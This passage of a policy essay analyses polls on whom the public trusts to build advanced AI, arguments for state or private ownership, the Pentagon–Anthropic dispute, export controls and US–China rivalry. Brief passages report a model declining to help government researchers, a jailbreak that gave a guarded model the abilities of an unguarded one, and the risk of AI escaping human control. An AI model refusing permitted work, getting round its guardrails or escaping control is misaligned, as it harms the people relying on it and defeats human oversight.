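| Importance of American leadership | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| Concern about Chinese leadership | 0.96* | 1.05* | 1.11 | 1.14 |

\* Too close to 1 to count as an effect in this sample.

People who care more about monitoring lean towards an international body and away from private firms. Concern about China pushes people towards the American government and American companies but does not raise support for either kind of partnership.

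Age, income and sex made a large difference, even between people who answer 8 on all three scales. For a woman of Generation Z (born from 1995 on) whose household earns less than $25,000 a year, the published coefficients give a 39% chance of answering "none", 23% of choosing the American government, about 14% each for a public-private partnership and a multinational one, and 2% for private firms. For a man born before 1965 whose household earns $100,000 or more, they give a 13% chance of answering "none", 6% of choosing the government, 49% for a public-private partnership, 24% for a multinational one, and 7% for private firms. Few respondents fit either description exactly, so these percentages are rough, but the difference between the two people is far too large to come from rounding.

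The two people in the example care equally about monitoring and about who leads, so it is harder to accept that "none" meant only "no opinion". The younger, poorer respondent may know less about the institutions on the list or trust them less, and we can't tell which from a single answer.

RAND published two accounts of this survey, which stressed different findings. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) stressed that 72% of respondents rated American leadership at 6 or higher out of 10, and concluded that the public agreed with the White House about winning the AI race. Sargent and colleagues stressed the preference for partnerships. The findings are compatible, since a person can want the United States to lead without wanting one company or government to run the resulting AI. RAND paid for the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts.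 Sargent had co-written a RAND paper on the value of a CERN-like body for AI, one of the survey's options, but respondents saw the options in random order.

Fathom, an American non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI developers, asked people to choose between pairs of alternatives. In its *AI Governance*, 53% preferred shared decision-making and 35% preferred leaving matters to companies, while 50% preferred public AI infrastructure and 37% preferred private companies. International coordination on AGI was preferred by 49%, and full American control of the country's own AI by 41%. Only 10% to 13% chose neither side, so many people who would choose no institution from a list will express a preference between two.

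A partnership of government and business was one of the most popular choices in the RAND survey. But when Fathom (2025) interviewed 2,036 Americans a few months later, between 28 August and 4 September 2025, only 43% were confident that government and tech companies could work together to regulate AI. The two results are consistent if people rank a partnership above the alternatives without thinking that it is good enough. Fox News found similar uncertainty among registered voters. Eight in ten wanted a careful approach to developing AI, but they agreed on little about who should regulate it (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

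### Companies and their bosses in 2026

In 2026 a new kind of poll asked about the builders by name. Veleonis, a consultancy in Washington, and the polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline on 2–4 May. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that 59% chose none of eight large companies or were unsure when asked which they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google came first with 10%, and the other seven shared 31%.

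The same voters readily named companies for other purposes, with 54% choosing Google for online search, 34% Apple for phone privacy and 30% Microsoft for office software. A dislike of naming companies to a pollster therefore does not fully explain the 59%. But that figure combines "none" with "unsure", so it does not show how many voters reject all eight companies.

Voters liked the older companies far more than the AI laboratories. More voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably than unfavourably, by an average of 20 points. For Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI, unfavourable views led by between 20 and 42 points. Veleonis attributed the gap to the first group having become known for shops, devices and software, and the second for AI and social media. That seems partly right, but 60% of these voters rarely or never use AI tools, so most of them know the laboratories only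 through the news, while they know Amazon as customers.

Veleonis sells advice to leaders on how technology and public opinion interact, and co/efficient sells polling and messaging. Both firms stand to gain customers if AI companies believe they have a problem with public trust. The commentary, in which a founder of Veleonis calls trust a "deployment constraint", therefore deserves scrutiny, but the questions about individual companies look ordinary.

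All eight executives in the survey had negative net ratings, including −3 for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, −33 for Dario Amodei of Anthropic, −51 for Sam Altman of OpenAI and −66 for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. A poll of Americans aged 18 to 34 that summer produced a different order. CNBC, a business news channel, and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 people whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* lists the share who did not trust each leader: 81% for Alex Karp and 79% for Peter Thiel, both of the data company Palantir, 75% for Amodei and for Sundar Pichai of Google, and about 70% for Altman, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Nadella had the lowest share, at 65%.

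Voters rated Amodei above Altman, but young adults rated him below. Age might explain the difference, but the format of the question is at least as likely an explanation. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* reports that 35% trusted Nadella and 65% did not. Those figures add up to 100%, so CNBC's poll apparently left no room for "don't know". Somebody who has never heard of Amodei can hardly say that she trusts him, whereas a favourability poll would normally let her say she has no view, without lowering his rating. Unlike a favourability rating, a yes-or-no question about trust therefore penalises executives for being unknown as well as for being disliked.

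British opinion of the companies seems no more favourable. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. YouGov is a commercial pollster with no evident stake in the answer, though this result measures how popular the companies are, not whether people find them acceptable.

### What can be said about change since 2018

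These are the surveys that come closest to asking about builders, with the differences that matter for comparing them.

| Survey | When and whom | What people judged | How they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | June 2018, 2,000 US adults | Developing AI in the public's interest | Rated each organisation | Universities 50%, military 49%, tech companies 44%, Facebook 19% |
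| Zhang and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2019, 524 researchers | Shaping advanced AI in the public's interest | Rated each from 0 to 3 | Scientific associations above 2, UN 1.74, US military 0.73 (researchers in the US) |
| Sargent and colleagues | March–April 2025, 2,000 US adults | Managing and operating advanced AI | Picked one, or none | "None" most common; partnerships led the named options |
| Veleonis | May 2026, 1,566 US voters | Developing AI responsibly | Picked one company, none or unsure | None or unsure 59%, Google 10% |
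| TechRadar (CNBC/Generation Lab) | August 2026, 1,088 Americans aged 18–34 | Acting responsibly on AI | Yes or no for each leader | Distrust from 65% (Nadella) to 81% (Karp) |

None of the later pollsters repeated the 2018 question, so there is no measured trend in whom Americans trust to build AI. Google's fall from 39% in 2018 to 10% in 2026 is mostly due to a change of format. In 2018 people could express confidence in every organisation they saw. The shares for the fifteen organisations add up to 570%, so the average respondent would have had confidence in nearly six of them. In 2026 each voter could choose only one of eight companies, so a voter with a fair amount of confidence in Google, Apple and Microsoft would have counted for one of them, or as "unsure" if she could not decide.

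Whether a poll asks about a company or its boss matters more than the task named in the question. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, changing "develop" to "manage" lowered most companies' scores by between two and six points. Microsoft was among the four firms that voters liked in May 2026, while its chief executive, Nadella, had a slightly negative net rating. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about the bosses as a group, without naming a company or a task. Polls about executives will tend to make the public look more hostile to the builders of AI than polls about companies do.

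OpenAI's standing has almost certainly got worse. In 2018 about as many people had confidence in it (40%) as had little or none (37%), but by May 2026 unfavourable opinions of it exceeded favourable ones by at least 20 points. The questions were different, and OpenAI had also changed. People were rating a non-profit working on safety in 2018 and a company with a well-known product and chief executive in 2026. Opinion of the firms ranked first and last in 2018 has changed less. Microsoft led the named companies then, and Nadella had the least bad rating in both 2026 polls. Facebook was last, and Zuckerberg had the worst of the ratings that Veleonis published, although young adults distrusted him no more than Altman or Musk.

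Americans had little faith in their government's ability to manage AI in 2018, and they have little now. In May 2026, 83% of voters distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly, yet 58% wanted more federal regulation. Among the young adults in CNBC's poll, 40% wanted the federal government to set the rules, 36% an independent expert body, and 8% no regulation at all. Fathom surveyed the subject in September 2024 and again a year later, and reported that people were using AI more but had no more confidence in the established institutions to govern it. Those surveys were only a year apart and covered governing AI, which people may judge differently from building it.

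Other research cannot fill these gaps. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that researchers often use perception, acceptance and trust interchangeably, and that hardly any study deals with AGI. More of the studies covered the United States than any other country, as is true of the builder surveys. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. That question named no builder, and someone may expect AI to do a great deal of good without wanting any existing company to make it. Flanders and Nungsari also warn that trust in technology companies, trust in regulators and trust in scientific experts are separate things.

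The pollsters' margins of error also understate the uncertainty. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a margin of 2.2 points for a survey of 2,000 adults, commissioned by the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, on who should govern AI development and whether anyone should build it. Fathom gave 2.17 points for its 2,036 interviews, and co/efficient gave 2.5 for its 1,566. All three match the formula for a simple random sample, 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of respondents. The formula does not account for weighting, people who ignored the text message, or the effect of question wording, which in these surveys is much larger than two points.

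The biggest gap in the RAND, Veleonis and CNBC polls is that they didn't offer university researchers or the military as a choice. These were the most trusted groups in 2018, each with the confidence of about half the public. So these polls can't show whether half of Americans would still trust a university or the army to build advanced AI, or would now answer "none" even with them on the list.

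## Should companies or the state build it?

A state project could put advanced AI under military or civilian control, and Americans have not trusted the two equally. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, they had far more confidence in the military than in the civilian government, with tech companies in between. The answer also depends on the state's role, because there are several options between letting a laboratory do as it likes and having the government own and run it.

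### From a free laboratory to a state project

| Arrangement | Who owns the laboratory | What the state can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free laboratory | Private investors | Only what general law covers | DeepMind in 2010 |
| Voluntary testing | Private investors | Nothing it can enforce | The White House commitments of 2023 |
| Licensing | Private investors | Whether a product may go on sale, and to whom | Medicines |
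| Public shareholding | Investors and the state | Whatever its votes or board seats allow | Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of 2026 |
| Partial control | Mostly private investors | What the company builds for it, and on what terms | Defence contractors |
| State project | The state | Everything | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs |

The state's power mostly grows towards the bottom of the table, but ownership and control do not grow together. A government that licenses models can keep one off the market without owning anything, whereas a public investment fund could own half of a company and leave every decision to its managers. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, Adam Thierer calls full government ownership "hard" nationalisation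 and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft". He opposes both. His "soft" category leaves out licensing, though a licence can restrict a company more than a shareholder does.

Officials can also gain influence without a formal arrangement. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post from 2025, imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading laboratory and asking to follow its progress: "It's nothing official, and we hope it doesn't become official." A company would find it hard to refuse, because existing laws on exporting military technology are broad enough for officials to use as a threat. The post's author admitted to knowing little about law and relied on chatbots for this point. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic in much the same way.

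### The case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led project in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and produce superintelligence soon afterwards, and he thought the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. He argued that a start-up could not protect superintelligence from a foreign intelligence service. He also thought an elected government should control it rather than a chief executive, because the government has a chain of command, courts and a constitution tested over two centuries. He expected the companies to survive as partners or contractors, somewhat like Boeing and Lockheed Martin in defence.

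*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes Aschenbrenner's vision as a contest with a similar Chinese project for "perpetual cosmic hegemony". Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written on superintelligence since the 1990s, favours private ownership, so his phrase is not neutral. But Aschenbrenner's case does rely heavily on the race with China. Someone who doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would win everything has less reason to hand the work to the state quickly.

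A second argument for national projects doesn't depend on the race. Fewer builders mean fewer chances for somebody to release a dangerous system or use one maliciously. If six companies each run a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If governments merged the six into two national projects with the same 5% risk each, the chance would fall to about 10%. Rivalry between the two governments could make both projects hastier, though, and if each project's risk rose above about 14%, the merger would no longer help. The calculation also treats the risks as independent, which favours the merger, because laboratories use similar methods and make similar mistakes. It leaves out the risk that the people in charge of a national project might misuse it.

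The forum post leaves open whether government control would be good on balance, and it cites a mixed record. Governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, moderately slowed the spread of missile technology, and failed to control cryptography. Advanced AI is like cryptography in that anyone can copy the finished software, but like nuclear weapons in that few have the equipment to make it.

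The main objection is that a state project would give the most capable AI to the people who already command the army and the police. Governments now need many people to analyse intelligence, write propaganda and keep order, and some of those people can refuse. Bostrom warns that AI able to do this work could make a coup easier. He also points out that the Manhattan Project had little outside supervision. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned of it after Franklin Roosevelt died. Aschenbrenner's case relies on the checks on an elected government, but secrecy suspended many of those checks in the Manhattan Project, which is the usual model for a state project.

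### The case for private owners

In Bostrom's alternative, open global investment, one or more companies develop AGI, sell shares to people worldwide and work under rules set by a host government. His fullest example has one American company listed on a stock exchange. Foreign governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The American government could vet the company's staff, block a product or halt development until the company met safety standards. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. The company would also spread its data centres over several countries to make seizure harder.

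The design relies on self-interest. Powerful people who own part of the company would have a personal reason to defend its property rights, and rival states might race less hard if they were due a share of the profits. Bostrom also argues that property law is old and well tested, while a new institution designed for AGI would have to work the first time. He thinks the present arrangement roughly resembles his model, so much of his practical advice is to resist nationalisation.

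Bostrom also disputes the assumption that a government project would be fairer. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American state project would leave out the other 95.8%. He compares state and company ownership using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in the project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 1 − 0.042, or 0.96. He estimates that it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's company shares, which is slightly more equal.

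The comparison works better for profits than for power. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If the founders held 1% of the shares and the public held the other 99%, the founders would have 91% of the votes. The numbers are only illustrative, and Bostrom would prefer votes to be spread widely. But founders of technology companies often keep control through special shares, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

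Thierer's argument is mainly economic. He sees a market as a process of discovery, in which rival companies try different ideas and customers show which ones work. If the state owned AI companies, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and competition would suffer. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument is strong against a single state laboratory but weaker against a fund that holds the same share of every large developer, because the fund would not have to choose between them. It also won't persuade people who think AI is developing too fast, since they may see slower innovation as a benefit.

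Private ownership concentrates power too. Americans can vote out a president but not Sam Altman, and even OpenAI's own directors failed to remove him. Bostrom answers that the government would still make the rules, so neither the company nor the state would have all the power. If there were several companies, competition would limit the power of each, though he concedes that it would also make their scruples less effective, because if one declined to sell a harmful product, another could sell it instead.

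### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the American government was buying advanced AI from private laboratories and letting them set some of the terms. Anthropic's Claude ran on classified military systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used it in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. In February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using Claude in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the company refused.

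On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) recounts. The designations allowed the department to bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products on department work. Officials have usually associated that power with hostile or compromised suppliers, such as a company that a foreign state might use to tamper with equipment. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because appeals under the two laws go to different courts.

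Anthropic won in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin struck down one supply chain risk designation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she considered it "unlawful retaliation". She permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A customer may reject a supplier's terms, but in her view the government may not then use its other powers to punish the supplier for refusing and for criticising it in public.

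Anthropic lost its case in Washington, where the federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The law at issue in California concerns an "adversary" who might compromise a military system, but the one at issue in Washington, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers "any person", so the majority saw no need for hostile intent. According to Steptoe, the majority relied on two incidents: the model had declined to help government researchers with some of their questions, and the company had objected that a possible operation would breach Claude's terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

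The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority was satisfied that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy on AI safety, had prompted the order. The department had skipped the steps the law requires before a designation, but the majority called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required the same malicious intent under both laws.

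On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few for a confident forecast. Until the court acts, the order stays in force for defence contracts, but contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in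 writing.

Elites were divided between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported Anthropic, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Some argued that the company's position strengthened America's lead in AI, and others that it agreed with Catholic teaching. A think tank aligned with President Trump backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced models pose (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Anthropic's warnings had won it moral approval from people worried about AI, but its opponents could also use them as evidence that it was a dangerous supplier.

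Both sides of the ownership debate can cite this dispute. Hegseth's defenders can say that an elected government should decide what its army does, and that a private company tried to keep a veto over lawful operations. Opponents of a state project can say that Anthropic could refuse only because it was a separate company. Someone in a state laboratory who objected to mass surveillance could resign but could not withhold a contract. The dispute does not settle which danger is greater, but it is evidence against the idea that private ownership alone prevents state interference.

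Anthropic estimates its losses from the exclusion in the billions of dollars, but no court has tested that estimate. Investors still put $81.3 billion into the company when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, more than in any earlier listing, according to Adevărul. Anthropic is now closer to the publicly traded company in Bostrom's example, but without the government's promise to leave it alone.

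### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, while the lawsuits were under way, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Fable 5 was a version of it with extra guardrails, meant for the public. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company responded by switching both models off for every customer.

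Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that the order followed a warning from a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. Amazon had found what the government called a jailbreak, a way round the guardrails that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. Amazon's warning is harder to dismiss because, as one of Anthropic's largest investors, it had something to lose by reporting the problem, but the warning does not show whether Fable was any worse than its rivals.

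On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Congress had passed no law requiring approval, but the department had in effect run a licensing scheme for two and a half weeks. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Altman as saying extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

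A licensing law would normally set conditions in advance and let a refused company appeal. Anthropic had neither protection when it lost access to its market. But Commerce acted within days of learning of a possible danger, and Congress would have taken far longer. Neither Commerce's order nor the Pentagon's stopped Anthropic from training a more capable model, though the ban on foreign employees probably slowed its research. The government controlled who could use advanced AI but left the decision to build it to the company.

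### Half the shares for the public

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make the big AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned investment fund. In a poll of 1,690 American adults by the research firm Verasight, 69% supported the idea (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). The timing probably helped, since technology companies accounted for nearly a third of American layoffs in the first half of 2026 while spending more on AI.

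Stanciuc lists the objections: the transfer would violate property rights and deter investors, economists dispute the forecasts of lost jobs, and the wording of the question may have raised support. Few respondents are likely to have thought hard about how such a fund would work, so the 69% is better evidence of what people want from AI companies than of support for this bill. The idea also drew interest on the right. Thierer cites reports that senior Trump officials had held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits.

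Bostrom's model is meant to prevent a compulsory transfer, although he would welcome a sovereign wealth fund that paid for its shares. A fund's control would depend on its share of the votes. With exactly half, it could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholder votes, but could not pass one alone. It would also profit when the companies grew. Citizens who received dividends from OpenAI might become less willing to let the government slow it down, and a government that relied on the income would have the same reason to hesitate.

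### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, days after the leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety, President Trump announced Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026; Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It is a task force that coordinates federal departments and does no research on AI systems itself, though its name suggests a Manhattan Project. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is a former corporate lawyer and financial regulator who became director of national intelligence in August. The other leaders include the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson.

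The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play. According to the Wall Street Journal, its charter calls for a review of how companies report hacks and other incidents and for stronger responses under existing government powers, but warns against regulation that would stifle competition. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton rejects a pause and compares his task to the government's in the early days of aviation, when it promoted flying and safety together.

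The forum post on government control predicted that governments would be more patient than companies. But Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as the founders of the private laboratories also said. Officials who think this way would have little reason to run a state project more slowly than a company would. The administration also seems content for companies to build. When the Justice Department set up a task force to work with Clayton's, the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*.

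Trump had also ordered federal agencies on 29 September to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The term can now mean any AI system in official American usage, including a chatbot that drafts letters, so pollsters and legislators who ask about "super intelligence" will need to say which meaning they intend.

### Wanting public control and doubting the government

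Americans were sceptical of the government before most of this happened. CBS News (2026) and YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults on 13–15 May, and two-thirds thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that people used AI appropriately. Majorities in every age group and at every level of education agreed. Democrats and independents were also doubtful, while Republicans were divided. The poll came ten weeks after Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the published questions were about AI in general, so the answers do not show whether the dispute hurt the Pentagon or the company.

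Two months later 69% backed Sanders's fund. If the same people had answered both polls in those proportions, at least 36% of them (69 + 67 − 100) would both support a public fund holding half the stock and doubt that the government will ensure AI is used properly. The polls had different samples and questions, so the figure is rough, but the overlap must be large.

Much of this is less contradictory than it looks, partly because CBS News asked people what they expected the government to do, while Verasight asked what they wanted. Somebody who wants strict control of AI but has seen Congress do little about it will answer the two questions differently. That would also explain why most voters in the Veleonis poll that same month distrusted Congress to regulate AI and still wanted more federal regulation. Receiving a share of the profits also requires less trust in officials than letting them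 run a laboratory, because the head of a state AI project has to judge when a system is safe, while a fund manager needs to be honest and keep good accounts.

People may also be ranking two institutions they distrust. Large majorities in the CBS News poll thought AI companies were promoting the technology to gain more power and to replace workers. Someone who believes that may want even a mediocre government to have some control over these companies, and still consider it unfit to build advanced AI alone.

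A further reason is probably that many respondents were judging the people in charge rather than the institution. Republicans have traditionally been more suspicious of federal power than Democrats, yet in May 2026, with a Republican president in office, they were the less doubtful group. If this explanation is right, public acceptance of a state project would depend on who had won the last election.

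## Which countries are regarded as acceptable builders?

Fear of a foreign builder can make a domestic one look better, as it did for the RAND respondents who worried most about China. Many officials and executives in Washington reason similarly. They may think AI is dangerous and its American developers flawed, and still conclude that the United States has to build it before China does.

### The entente strategy

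Dario Amodei of Anthropic stated this view most clearly in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy, much as the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Amodei expected more and more countries to accept, until the isolated adversaries were better off giving up the contest and taking the same offer. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the dominance they had when the Soviet Union fell.

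This plan uses a country's form of government to decide whether it qualifies as a builder, which leaves open what happens when a democracy behaves badly. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, accused Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while supplying AI to the armed forces of a president who had just invaded another country. The article is a polemic, but the plan does have this gap, because voters can elect a government that nobody should trust with military superiority.

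In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei later added the condition that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance is consistent with that condition. But a company can enforce it only through its own contracts, and the Pentagon can buy from another company.

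### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied to Amodei within days in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He argued that an entente would almost certainly make China race too, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark called this a "suicide race" because he expects people to build AGI before they know how to control it, so both countries would lose whichever finished first. He added that Amodei also believes AI could escape human control, and merely predicts that the entente would avoid this.

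In an invented example, an American official gives a score of 100 to the United States building AGI first and controlling it, 20 to China doing so, 60 to both countries agreeing to wait, and 0 to anyone losing control. She thinks the United States has a 70% chance of finishing first. If p is the chance that the first AGI is uncontrollable, racing has an expected score of (1 − p) × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20), or 76 × (1 − p). This falls below 60, the score for waiting, once p rises above about 21%.

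If the United States stops alone, China builds AGI by itself, and the official expects a score of 20 × (1 − q), where q is the chance that China loses control of it. If q is the same as p, she should race however great the danger. If China would take more care without a competitor, stopping alone can score higher. With p at 80% and q at 20%, racing is worth 15 and stopping alone 16. So an official can accept everything Tegmark says about the danger and still race, as long as she thinks that China won't stop and would be no more careful alone. One reader commented under Tegmark's post that the winning move was "agreement" and not simply refusing to play. Another thought the main question was whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Somebody who fears a permanent dictatorship most would score a Chinese victory at 0, so for her stopping alone could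 never be better than racing.

Tegmark's own proposal doesn't require the United States and China to trust each other at the start. Each government would set safety standards for AI at home, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell "tool AI", his name for controllable systems that help with specific goals, but could not deploy AGI until they had shown quantitatively that they could control it. He would also apply the standards to development, as governments do for research that could start a pandemic. The two countries would then have a reason to align their rules and press others to adopt them. The difficulty is that the first country to adopt the standards will have stopped alone until the other follows. Tegmark thinks self-interest is enough to make a government accept this, but that is true only of a government that already shares his estimate of the danger.

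### DeepSeek as rival and as threat

In 2024 many American investors and officials thought Chinese laboratories were well behind. They changed their minds after DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, published R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on, excluding earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called DeepSeek's success a wake-up call.

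Within weeks several governments had also decided that DeepSeek was a security risk. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app because it was dissatisfied with the company's answers about personal data. Taiwan, Australia and several American states barred it from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. Officials worried mainly that DeepSeek stored users' data in China, where the law obliges companies to help the intelligence services.

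The bans covered DeepSeek's product but did not stop the company from training another model. R1 also remained available in the countries concerned, because anyone could download its parameters. Microsoft and Amazon were offering it to their cloud customers before the end of January. American companies evidently accepted a Chinese laboratory as the builder of a model, provided that somebody else operated it. OpenAI wanted stricter treatment, and in March 2025 it described DeepSeek to the American government as state-subsidised and state-controlled and suggested banning Chinese models in allied countries. It was asking for protection from a competitor, but the security concern could still be valid.

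A country can be seen as a rival that may win the race, or as a threat that may harm the people who use its products or become its targets. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, combined the two ideas in November 2026, when he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, slowing American laboratories makes Americans less safe, however badly those laboratories behave.

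Opponents of export controls took DeepSeek's success as evidence that China could manage without the best American chips. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. American officials have since claimed that DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, trained models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, in The Indian Express, describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest the same. If the study is sound, Chinese laboratories caught up partly by using chips that the controls were meant to keep from them.

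### The view from China

China's government rejects the idea that a country's political system should decide whether it may build AI. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, under which all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use the technology. It opposes exclusive groups that keep others from obtaining AI, a description that fits the entente Amodei proposed a year later. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. An equal right to build suits a country that cannot buy the best chips. When American legislators moved to tighten controls on chips in July 2026, Beijing called the controls a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

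China's government is less open at home. It blocks ChatGPT, and a company must pass a security assessment and register the model before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. In effect, China licenses AI products and keeps out the leading American ones, so it judges foreign AI much as Italy and Australia judged DeepSeek.

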